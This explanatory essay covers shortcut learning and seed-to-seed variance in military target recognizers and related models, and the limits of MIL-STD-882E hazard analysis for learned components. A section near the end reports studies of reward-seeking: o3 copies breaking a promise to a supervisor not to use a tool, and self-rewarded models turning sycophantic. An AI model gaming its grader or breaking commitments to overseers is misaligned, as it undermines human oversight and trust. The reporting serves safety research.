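The best-known story about a network learning a shortcut is military, and it probably never happened. In the version in Defense One's *Neural nets find niche* (2008), scientists trained a network on photographs of trees with and without tanks beneath them. It was right every time until they tried new pictures. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on days with a bright blue sky, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks. The article warns that the story might be apocryphal.

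*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the story, which disagree on almost everything, including the date (the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War), the tanks (American, Soviet or plywood) and the cue (clouds, shadows, the time of day or how the film was developed). Versions that name a source trace back to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, in which the sunny photographs are the ones with tanks. That article, which *Detecting Tanks* quotes, calls the story a "legend", but a book Hubert Dreyfus published the same year tells it without using that word.

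The most likely origin of the tank story is a question from an audience member. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, at which a speaker described a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin objected that one picture was obviously from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy one, so the network might only be measuring brightness. There is no sign that anyone confirmed this. At about that time Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall were building a tank recognizer for aerial photographs, and their method included a step to remove overall brightness. Kanal later wrote that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. If theirs was the system Fredkin heard about, they could not have answered the rumor because the reports were classified.

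*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also argues that if biased data often ruined real systems, critics would have real examples and would not need a fictional one. Developers now routinely vary the brightness of training images and start from networks already trained on millions of varied photographs. They can also make heat maps showing which parts of an image influence the answer, which should expose a network that ignores the tank. The paper's argument is a fair challenge to anyone who relies on the legend, but for radar, researchers have had a real example since 2004.

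### What networks learn from the ground around a vehicle

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds one image from many echoes received along the path of a moving aircraft or satellite. It works at night and through cloud, which makes it attractive for target recognition. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where the beam could not reach. The ground around it appears as a speckled pattern called clutter.

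For more than 25 years, researchers have tested their recognizers on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, including tanks, personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. The Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released it in the late 1990s. In the standard test, a network trains on images taken at a depression angle of 17° (the angle of the radar beam below horizontal) and then classifies images taken at 15°. Deep networks now classify about 99% of them correctly.

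Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, recounts long-standing doubts about high scores on MSTAR. Schumacher and Rosenbach showed in 2004 that several recognition methods did well on MSTAR by exploiting background clutter shared by the training and test images. In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing used heat maps to examine a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles. Belloni and colleagues (2021) found that removing the clutter from the images given to a trained classifier cut its accuracy from 98% to 33%, nearly as much as masking the vehicle, which cut it to 27%.

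In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much the vehicle, its shadow and the clutter each contribute to the score for the correct class. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result fairly among its contributors. The calculation amounts to blanking out all three parts of the image, putting them back one at a time in each of the six possible orders, and averaging how much each one raises the score.

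Across eight networks, clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total, and in four of them its share was larger than the vehicle's. The network that relied most on clutter also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so a program that chose its recognizer by test score would have picked that one. In the one training run described in detail, clutter's share rose early, as one would expect of an easy cue.

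All the vehicles stood on flat grassland, so a person looking at the scenes would see little difference between them. But the height, density and moisture of vegetation change how strongly it reflects radar. Li and colleagues found that the brightness of the vehicle relative to the clutter, the radar reflections from the ground, differed between vehicle classes in a similar way in the training and test images. They then adjusted the clutter at random so that this ratio no longer revealed the class. The networks relied on the clutter less, but the larger ones continued to use its texture. A safety analyst would have needed to suspect both the brightness of the grass in the radar images and its texture.

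### Recognition with the vehicle removed

Shaya asked whether newer data and newer networks had solved the problem. The newer data are ATRNet-STAR, a set of about 97,000 usable images of 40 vehicle types in five scenes. The vehicles are civilian cars, buses and trucks, so the results carry over to military targets only by analogy. For the main experiments he used ConvNeXt-Small, a modern network already trained on photographs, and ran each of them with three seeds. In some runs he set a square around the vehicle to zero, and in others he set everything outside the square to zero. The accuracies, in percent, were:

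| Test | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard test | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, held-out images from the two training scenes | 96.8 | 75.6 | 94.7 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, three new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

The network that scored 73.3% on MSTAR received only a 16-pixel-wide frame around the edge of the image. In ATRNet-STAR the vehicles are not always centered, so the position of the blank square that masked them might have helped the network identify them. Shaya tested this with a network that received only the outline of the mask, and it scored 5.2%.

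Shaya trained a new network for each kind of input, so the 73.3% shows how much the background alone reveals about the class, not how much a network that sees the whole image depends on the background. Belloni and colleagues came closer to measuring dependence, because they altered the input of a network that was already trained. But a picture with a hole in it is unlike the images the network was trained on, and that may explain part of the drop they found.

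The change of scene is better evidence that the whole-image network depended on the background. Its accuracy fell from 96.8% on the two simple scenes it had trained on to 22.8% in factory, urban and woodland scenes. The network given only the vehicle did better there, at 30.8%, because the extra information in the background had become misleading. All three seeds gave nearly the same overall accuracy, as expected if the failure were structural.

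Still, the background explains only part of the collapse, since removing it recovers 8 of the 74 lost points. The vehicle-only network also fell far, from 94.7%, but about two-thirds of its input was still ground or shadow, because the visible square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle fits in a box 45 pixels wide. The experiment therefore cannot separate the harm done by the remaining ground from the difficulty of recognizing a vehicle in new surroundings.

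Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data for later adaptation) that had learned from about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, against 73.3% and 63.3% for ConvNeXt. Despite its greater experience of radar, it was therefore better at using the background. The standard test did not show this difference, because both networks scored 99.1% on whole MSTAR images. In the new scenes, SARATR-X scored only 16.8% on whole images and 26.1% on vehicles alone.

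Shaya suggests that SARATR-X learned terrain texture during its earlier training, when it had to fill in missing parts of radar images, but he did not test this. He tried only one foundation model with one training recipe. In the benchmark's official results, SARATR-X does slightly better than ConvNeXt on new scenes, so the ranking of the two depends on how researchers train them.

### Missing angles and missing vehicles

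A radar image also changes with the depression angle, because shadows lengthen or shorten and different parts of the vehicle reflect the beam. Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of the four angles in ATRNet-STAR (15°, 30°, 45° and 60°) and tested each network at the angles he had left out of its training. Each network trained on 230 images per vehicle type, regardless of how many angles they came from.

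Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not improve accuracy. For a gap of 15°, accuracy ranged from 37% to 73% and was lowest at the steepest angle. An engineer who knew only the size of the gap could predict that accuracy would fall, but not by how much.

In practice, a military library would probably hold images of most vehicles at most angles and lack a few. Shaya imitated this by giving the network images of 30 of the 40 types at both the training angle and the test angle, and images of the other ten at the training angle only. The extra images of the 30 types made the network worse at recognizing the other ten, although one might expect them to help with the test angle in general. When the two angles were 15° and 60°, accuracy on the ten types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4%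 when no type had images at 60°. For 15° and 45° it was 28.7% instead of 41.0%, and for 30° and 45° the difference was small.

At the 45° gap, the network assigned 89.5% of the images of missing types to one of the 30 types it had learned at 60°, compared with the 75% expected from uniform guessing. Shaya's explanation is that the network had learned to treat the general appearance of a 60° image as a sign that the vehicle was one of those 30 types. The image collection schedule had created this shortcut. The network was right 68.6% of the time on those 30 types, so its users would have had some reason to trust it at that angle.

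This case is also evidence that design documents can reveal something about how a system will fail. The training plan lists which vehicles lack images at which angles, and the system has access to its own depression angle. Shaya proposes that the system calculate the gap for each candidate vehicle and pass the image to a human analyst when the gap is large, which requires no knowledge of the weights. But no one could have learned from the plan that adding correct, relevant images of some vehicles would make the recognizer worse at recognizing others.

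### Finding and reducing shortcuts

Defenders of learned recognizers can reply that researchers did find all these cues, often with little extra work. Shaya's background controls need two extra training runs for each setting. Developers who know about a shortcut can counter it, for instance by pasting vehicles onto other backgrounds, training on cropped images or adding a penalty to the loss.

Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, took the last approach by adding a second network that learns to give vehicle features more weight and background features less. On the standard MSTAR test, the accuracy of an older network called VGG16 rose from 92.8% to 98.6%, and three other networks also improved. But the test images have the same telltale clutter as the training images, so a higher score does not prove that the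 networks stopped using it. They did not test the networks on new backgrounds, which could have settled the question.

Developers can also try to design the architecture to block shortcuts. *You Only Look Omni Gradient Backpropagation for Moving Infrared Small Target Detection* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) deals with infrared sensors of the kind used for missile warning, whose targets may be only a few pixels across. Fine detail helps to locate such targets, but the researchers say that a direct path for that detail encourages a network to memorize superficial patterns. They kept the path but stopped training from adjusting the earlier layers through it. The detection score on one data set rose from 71.6 to 82.9 out of 100. An ordinary path without the block already reached 81.4, so most of the gain came from the detail rather than the protection against shortcuts.

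Design choices like these can make a suspected shortcut less likely, but developers still have to train and test the network to find out whether the choices worked. The same is true of Shaya's controls. Their results apply to a particular combination of data, network and training recipe, as the difference between ConvNeXt and SARATR-X shows, so developers must repeat the controls when any of these changes.

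A mask around the target also reveals only cues that lie outside the target. In the standard MSTAR test, the training and test images show the same individual vehicles, so a network could learn the peculiarities of one T-72 tank, and masking would not reveal this. Dong and colleagues trained VGG16 on images of a single T-72 and tested it on five others, some of which probably carried different equipment. It recognized one of them in 95.6% of images and another in only 79.7%. Their correction for the background raised the second figure to 80.2%.

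## How differently can equally accurate models behave?

In Shaya's radar experiments, the models trained from three different seeds had nearly the same overall accuracy in new scenes. Three copies are too few to show how much chance matters. Other researchers have trained one design dozens or hundreds of times, changing only the random seed. After confirming that the copies had nearly equal held-out accuracy, they ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal behavior that an ordinary held-out test does not show. If only some copies fail, that behavior depends on the random seed and not just the design.

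In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues applied this method to image classifiers, medical systems and language models. They asked how large the differences between copies were, whether held-out accuracy predicted them, and whether they were systematic or noise. The method can understate the differences, because a few dozen seeds produce only some of the models that a design allows.

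### Fifty copies of one image classifier

ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and ResNet-50 is a widely used network for classifying them. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of it. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million photographs, and adapted it to ImageNet 30 times, varying only the random choices in this last stage of training. They tested both sets of copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on heavily distorted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

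| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. Their average accuracy on the pixelated photographs was below 20%, and if their scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would be about 11 percentage points apart. Developers could not have used accuracy on ordinary photographs to pick the good copies, because it had no detectable correlation with accuracy on the distorted ones.

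Extra training data did not remove the problem. BiT copies varied less than ResNet-50 copies on pixelated photographs but more when the contrast changed. But switching from ResNet-50 to BiT raised accuracy on pixelated photographs by 36 points, far more than any choice of seed could have. The design and its training data largely determined the copies' average accuracy, and the seed moved each copy above or below that average.

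Copies with the same accuracy can also make different mistakes. The ResNet-50 copies had almost equal scores on ObjectNet, but an average pair gave different labels to 51% of the images. On ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object, they disagreed on 25%. Some disagreement on ObjectNet is inevitable because three-quarters of the answers were wrong and there are many possible wrong labels. But a failure mode is a specific mistake, such as calling an ambulance a tank, so two copies with the same score can have different failure modes.

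### A camera that no copy had seen

A military recognizer may have to work with a new sensor. D'Amour and colleagues tested a similar change with a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies of the network on images from four types of camera, then tested them on images from a fifth.

The copies' scores varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. The new camera's set was much smaller, with 287 images compared with 3,712, which could by itself make the scores vary more. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that chance would produce so large a difference less than 1% of the time. They also compared how closely two copies' predicted probabilities matched the true frequency of disease. The two copies were nearly identical in this respect on each familiar camera but clearly different on the new one.

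For a weapon, this second result may matter more than the accuracy. Suppose a recognizer passes an image to a human whenever its confidence is below 90%, a threshold engineers set with the old sensor. With the new sensor, one copy could still refer the doubtful images while another stays confident in its wrong answers.

The evidence from a third medical system was weaker. Ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions varied more on some skin types than overall. The difference looked systematic for one skin type, but sampling noise could easily explain it for another.

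### A hundred copies of a language model

The widest differences come from language models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took 100 identical copies of BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, and trained each to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the examples.

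All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of those examples on average. The researchers then tested the copies on sentences that require some grammar, such as recognizing that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on sentences of this kind ranged from 0% to 66%.

Guessing would have given 50%, so the copies that scored near 0% had learned a rule. They judged that the second sentence followed from the first whenever all its words appeared in the first. This shortcut works well on the training data, where the second sentence usually follows from the first when the two share most of their words.

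*BERTs of a feather* also gives some reason for optimism about testing, because the copies were reasonably consistent on five of the stress test's six main categories. An engineer who tested one copy would therefore have learned a good deal about the other 99, but could have been badly wrong about how they would do on the sixth. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later found that the copies that used grammar and the copies that relied on shared words ended up in separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights. The two groups had learned different solutions, and a little more or less training would probably not have turned one into the other.

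D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT. They trained the underlying language model five times from scratch and adapted each version 20 times. The seeds used in both stages affected the results. They also measured how strongly the copies associated occupations with men or women when working out whom a pronoun referred to. The correlation between these associations and actual employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across copies of one design. An earlier comparison of different types of system had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the design.

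### Separating real differences from luck

Copies can also score differently because one happens to do well on the particular images in a test set without being better in general. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured this effect with 60,000 copies of a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes.

When fully trained, the most accurate copy beat the least accurate by 1.4 points. Jordan split the test images into halves and found that the top quarter of copies on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so nearly all of their apparent advantage was luck. The copies' mistakes on different images were also close to independent. For instance, 36.2% of copies got one difficult image right and 60.7% got another. If these successes were independent, 21.97% of copies would get both right, and 21.83% did.

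This gives a way to estimate how much the copies really differ:

real variance ≈ observed variance − (1/n²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

where n is the number of test images and pᵢ is the share of copies that get image i wrong. The last term is the variance that independent mistakes would produce. In Jordan's experiment the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points and luck accounted for 0.145, which leaves a real standard deviation of only about 0.03. Training a recognizer many times and keeping the copy with the best held-out score is therefore close to useless, at least for networks as stable as these.

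The formula also shows that luck cannot explain the results on pixelated photographs. With 50,000 test images and an average accuracy of 19.7%, independent mistakes would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, but the observed standard deviation was 2.4 points.

Jordan found the same contrast in a separate experiment with 1,000 copies of an ImageNet classifier. The real standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. The random seed therefore mattered more on images unlike the training data, and Jordan could not explain why. Still, a quarter of a point is small, and many engineers would accept it. The size of the effect depends heavily on the task and the stress test, and nobody has a formula that predicts it from the design.

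Developers can influence how much copies vary. In Jordan's experiments, removing 80% of the training images lowered average accuracy to the same level as removing the random flips, shifts and cut-outs that developers apply to the images. But removing the flips, shifts and cut-outs produced 3.5 times as much variance between runs.

### Proofs that hold for one copy

A verifier is a program that tries to prove mathematically that changing each pixel of an image by at most ε cannot change a network's answer. The network's certified robustness is the share of test images for which the verifier succeeds. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how this share varies between copies of a network.

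One study trained ten copies of a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and stopped each copy when it reached 99.4% accuracy. It did the same for detecting frost in pictures of the surface of Mars, stopping at 84%. A verifier then had five minutes per image to find a proof, for 100 images per copy.

The digit networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points between copies. At ε = 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of the images on average, but the standard deviation between copies was 28.9 points. A program could therefore train one copy that looks well protected and another, equally accurate, for which the verifier can prove very little.

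For the Mars networks, the standard deviation of certified robustness was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on ε. Most of these figures are not much larger than chance could produce. With 100 images, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points, and the observed figure was 6.3 or lower at five of the six values of ε. Le and Cao also found that copies that did well on one half of the Mars images often did not do well on the other half, with correlations as low as 0.31. They warn that a seed that does well on some images may not do well on others. The low correlations may also mean that the copies did not differ much in the first place. For the digits, the correlations were at least 0.97, so those copies did differ.

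The experiment covers only ten seeds and one small architecture. A missing proof can also mean that the verifier ran out of time, so some copies may be just as robust but harder to analyze. Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers proposing ways to improve certified robustness. None reported how uncertain its results were, and the largest improvement was 9.85 points, well below the variation between seeds for the digit networks.

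A proof about one set of weights holds for those weights, but if a contractor retrains the same design with a new seed, the verifier has to start again.

### When ordinary accuracy is a good guide

There is good evidence that held-out accuracy predicts off-distribution accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models on ordinary data and on data from changed conditions, including satellite images and photographs of wildlife. Models that did better on one generally did better on the other, and the relationship was nearly linear. It held across architectures, amounts of training data and training times.

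This result and the repeated-training experiments can both be right, because those experiments compare copies with the same held-out accuracy. Suppose a group of models has held-out accuracies spread evenly from 50% to 90%, and off-distribution accuracy rises by one point for each point of held-out accuracy, with a random scatter of 2.4 points. The correlation is then about 0.98. But among copies that all have a held-out accuracy of 76%, only the scatter remains, and held-out accuracy can't be used to choose between them. *Accuracy on the Line* supports using held-out accuracy to compare models that differ widely.

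Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the line, with weaker correlations for some artificial distortions and for a collection of tissue images. Teney and colleagues argue that larger networks and data sets cannot by themselves supply the missing knowledge of the task. Developers of a weapon also need labeled images from a new theater to find out whether the line holds there and how far accuracy falls.

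### When training changes what a model responds to

Researchers have tested current language models for a less visible difference. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model that does what its users want and a model that does whatever the grader rewards will give the same answers whenever the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to tell the two models apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

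Researchers took OpenAI's o3 at several stages of a training run that included no safety training. At each stage they made two copies and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could complete only with a certain editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

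Early in the run, the copy trained to expect a grader that rewarded finishing broke its promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. Late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%. The researchers also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader as training went on. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and the evidence was mixed on the other two. The model's choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed much less.

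The experiment shows that a model's behavior can come to depend on something that ordinary tests do not vary. It does not measure the effect of the seed, because these models were successive stages of one run and were not equally accurate. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the finding with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but found no such dependence.

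Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, varied the random seed in what he calls mostly a toy project. He trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, 60 times on the same questions in the same order, and had the model score its own answers from 0 to 9. The copies developed different personalities. Some claimed to have feelings, one adopted the manner of a party loyalist, and another filled its answers with praise for their quality. The project is an extreme case, because there was no outside standard for a good answer and so little in the training kept the copies similar. Zhong also used two ways of asking for the score, with 30 seeds each, and did not match the copies for accuracy.

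Researchers are trying to replace such surprises with predictions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a related approach, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form the equation is

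change in the trait's share = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

where the covariance (Cov) measures how far reward and trait go together. Suppose that half of a model's answers are overconfident, that these earn an average reward of 0.6, and that the rest earn 0.4. The covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so if training favors answers in proportion to their reward, the share of overconfident answers rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. This happens even if nobody meant to reward overconfidence. In a small simulation, the equation tracked such traits very well. A trait that never appeared in the model's answers could not spread, however useful it would have been.

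*Physics of RL* uses another toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because pursuing reward works in every environment. If this is right, a developer could learn something about a model's likely behavior from the training plan. But to use the Price equation, developers have to name a trait in advance and measure its covariance with reward, which requires sampling answers from an existing model.

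### What an architecture can guarantee

Some behavior is the same in every copy because the architecture permits nothing else. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, demonstrated this with networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. He built them so that rotating the input always rotates the prediction by the same amount. Suppose that the network predicts p and the right answer is q. After a rotation R, it predicts Rp and the right answer is Rq. Rotation does not change lengths, so the error is

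‖Rp − Rq‖ = ‖R(p − q)‖ = ‖p − q‖

This argument does not depend on the weights, so it holds for every seed and at every point in training. An analyst could have derived the argument from the design documents.

Wang trained networks with built-in symmetry on a limited range of orientations and tested them on others. Over five seeds, their error at new orientations was the same as at familiar ones, up to rounding. For larger networks without the symmetry, the error at the worst new orientation was typically 13 to 17 times as high, depending on the task. Training these ordinary networks on every orientation removed most of the gap, but did not guarantee exactly equal error across orientations.

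The guarantee does not limit the size of the error. In one of Wang's tests, the error at every orientation was 43% of the error from predicting that nothing would change. The symmetry must also hold in the world. An overhead photograph of a tank is still plausible after it is rotated. In a radar image, however, the vehicle's shadow points away from the radar, so turning the vehicle is not the same as rotating the image, and a network with this symmetry built in would treat two different situations as the same.

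Designers can guarantee other properties in the same way. If they remove the background input from the two-cue recognizer, no seed can produce a copy that uses the background. But they can do this only for a cue they have already identified and can separate from the target.

Even where the architecture gives no guarantee, the training data can make copies behave alike. When the data clearly favor one cue, nearly every copy will use it, right or wrong, and tests on a few copies will reveal much about the rest. The seed matters most when the data barely distinguish between two solutions, as with word order in BERT's training sentences. Developers seldom know beforehand where the data are this ambiguous. A program that retrains a fielded recognizer with the same design and similar data can usually expect about the same held-out accuracy, but it has to repeat the stress tests on the new copy.

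## What goes wrong when fault trees and failure-mode analysis meet a learned component?

The US Navy has tried the hazard analyses of MIL-STD-882E on a system with learned parts. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) ran the trial with Loren Edwards and describe it in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*. The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which certifies the safety of Navy weapons, paid for the trial. The system was fictional, but the team modeled its architecture and code on real Navy research.

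In the scenario, two pickup trucks carry two identical robots part of the way to a single recipient, and each robot walks the rest with a package. The robots follow GPS waypoints from a learned mission planner. Near the recipient, a convolutional network takes over the steering and searches color and infrared images for the recipient's side profile. Most of its training images are synthetic, including the buildings, rain and darkness in the background. The packages are hazardous, so giving one to the wrong person is a catastrophic mishap. The robots must also arrive together, because the recipient will not wait for a second package and the late robot might give it to someone else. Two guided missiles aimed at one target would pose much the same problem.

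The team began with functional hazard analysis and found no gaps in it. A wrong delivery is equally catastrophic whether a network or a hand-written rule causes it, so engineers can rate the severity without knowing how the function works. The team ran into trouble when they had to decide how to check the software.

### How much checking a function needs

Under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, engineers give each software function a software control category from 1 to 5:

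1. The software controls hazardous hardware, and nothing else can step in to prevent a mishap.
2. Independent safety mechanisms have time to step in, or the software displays a warning on which an operator must act at once.
3. A person or another device must complete the software's command, and redundant, independent safeguards cover every hazardous condition.
4. The software gives operators safety-related information, but they don't have to act on it to avoid a mishap.
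5. The software has no effect on safety.

They combine the category with the severity of the worst mishap to get a software criticality index:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigor, which is the set of analyses and tests the program must carry out. An index of 4 requires only safety testing. An index of 3 adds analysis of the requirements and architecture, 2 adds the design, and 1 adds the code. If nothing can stop the robot's recognizer in time, it belongs in category 1 and has an index of 1. This scheme is still current. AEDC, an Air Force test organization, letters the categories A to E in its safety rules but keeps the level-of-rigor tables (AEDC, 2026).

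A program that skips any of the tasks for index 1 must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The program manager then either pays for the missing work or seeks formal acceptance of the risk. The standard therefore doesn't ban a component that nobody can analyze. The people affected, according to Nagy and Sivapragasam, include a program manager who accepts the risk under pressure to meet a military requirement and a warfighter who assumes that the system is safe.

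### Full coverage of a network's code

The tasks for index 1 include a demanding form of code coverage, which measures how much of a program its tests have run. For levels 1 to 3, the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities recommend tests that run every statement. For levels 1 and 2, the tests should also make every condition and decision come out both true and false. Level 1 alone adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself.

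Suppose a program releases a bomb if the bomb is armed and either the pilot or the computer has commanded release. There are eight combinations of these three conditions, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Armed | Pilot commands | Computer commands | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in arming, the first and third only in the pilot's command, and the last two only in the computer's. If the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or" between the two commands, the test in the first row would have exposed the mistake. The method works well here because the program's decisions determine its behavior.

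The two-cue recognizer makes only one decision, whether its score is above zero. With weights of either (0.8, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.8), it gives a tank in the desert a score of 1 and a truck on a road a score of −1. These two tests therefore achieve full MC/DC for either version, and both versions pass, including the one that relies mainly on the background.

A full-size network has the same problem. Its code repeats multiplications and additions, and processing almost any image runs nearly all of it. Engineers could count each ReLU as a decision and look for images that switch it both on and off. But no requirement specifies when a particular ReLU should be on, so they would have nothing to compare the result with.

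Other level 1 tasks pose the same difficulty. Developers must verify that every variable in safety-critical code has a predefined behavior, and reviewers must look for unintended functionality. A recognizer that relies on the texture of grass has unintended functionality, but it lies in the weights, and nobody has defined in advance what any weight should do.

Verifiers can prove limited properties of small networks, as in Le and Cao's experiments, so Nagy and Sivapragasam's conclusion that current methods cannot analyze a trained system is too strong. Coverage tests also remain useful for the ordinary code that loads the images and passes on the answers. But the tasks listed for level 1 do not assess the part of the system that decides who gets the package. The buyer and the developer may agree to change the list, so they could replace MC/DC with a method better suited to networks if they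 knew of one.

### What the Navy team proposed

The first of Nagy and Sivapragasam's six recommendations is to score each function. A function gets one point if its developers build it from approximations, such as simulated data, and another if they build it from a sample of the cases it will handle. Any function that scores at least one point is an "AI Type" function and needs special scrutiny. To decide on the first point, engineers ask whether another developer could have produced different statistics under the same conditions. This question is close to the idea of underspecification, although in the repeated-training experiments even the same developers got different models from the same recipe.

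For each such function, engineers record which algorithm they chose, why ordinary code would not do the job, and why the function needs its degree of autonomy. Under the remaining recommendations, the team adds questions about the data to the subsystem hazard analysis. The team asks whether corrupted inputs would call for more training data, whether the developers can find enough, and whether that data would resemble the real corruption. It also asks how the developers collected the data and how well the data matches conditions in service.

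These are sensible questions, and asking whether the training images contain enough clutter might have led someone to look at the grass in MSTAR. But the analyst depends on the developer's answers, and an answer such as "The simulation is representative" identifies no failure mode.

The team's detailed example also covered an easy case, the mission planner's naive Bayes classifier, which chooses among five classes using 17 attributes. Such a classifier multiplies probabilities from a table that a reviewer can read entry by entry. The paper contains no comparable analysis of the convolutional network that identifies the recipient. Parts of the software were also unfinished, so the trial showed where the standard process gets stuck but did not test whether asking the new questions uncovers failures.

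A year later, Nagy's *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (2022) turned the questions into documents that a contract could require. He calls training data the "Achilles heel" for anyone buying such a system, because there was no official guidance on how much data is enough or how good it must be.

In *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, Nagy and Miller (2021) consider the code check impractical for learned functions and propose avoiding it by having a human take part in the function. This lowers the function's criticality, so the check is no longer necessary. Human involvement can limit the harm from an error, but the engineers still know no more about how the network fails.

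### A branch that ends too soon

Suppose an analyst draws a fault tree for a delivery to the wrong person, and one branch leads to "recognizer takes a bystander for the recipient". If the recognizer were a relay, the analyst would continue down to welded contacts and a broken spring, and look up how often each occurs. But the tree has only weights below the recognizer's mistake, and none of them is broken, since the network has done exactly the arithmetic that its developers gave it.

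The analyst can end the branch there, but then has to estimate the probability of that particular mistake in the place where the weapon will operate. Overall test accuracy does not give that probability. Nagy and Miller discuss an algorithm that is right 90% of the time when it distinguishes missile launchers from church steeples and hospital towers. They treat this as a 10% likelihood that it will target a church or hospital, which does not follow. If 5% of the test images show hospitals, the algorithm could mistake every hospital for a launcher and still be right 90% of the time. It could also never make that mistake, if all its errors were missed launchers.

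The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities advise analysts to set the failure probability of software to one in quantitative fault trees. Suppose an operator watches the robot and overlooks 1 in 50 wrong deliveries. If the recognizer's failure probability is one, the chance of an unstopped wrong delivery is also 1 in 50. This shows how much the design relies on the operator. No recognizer can make the result worse, provided that the operator still overlooks only 1 in 50 of the cases that fool the recognizer. The operator may overlook more of them, because a person who looks like the recipient in profile may fool both.

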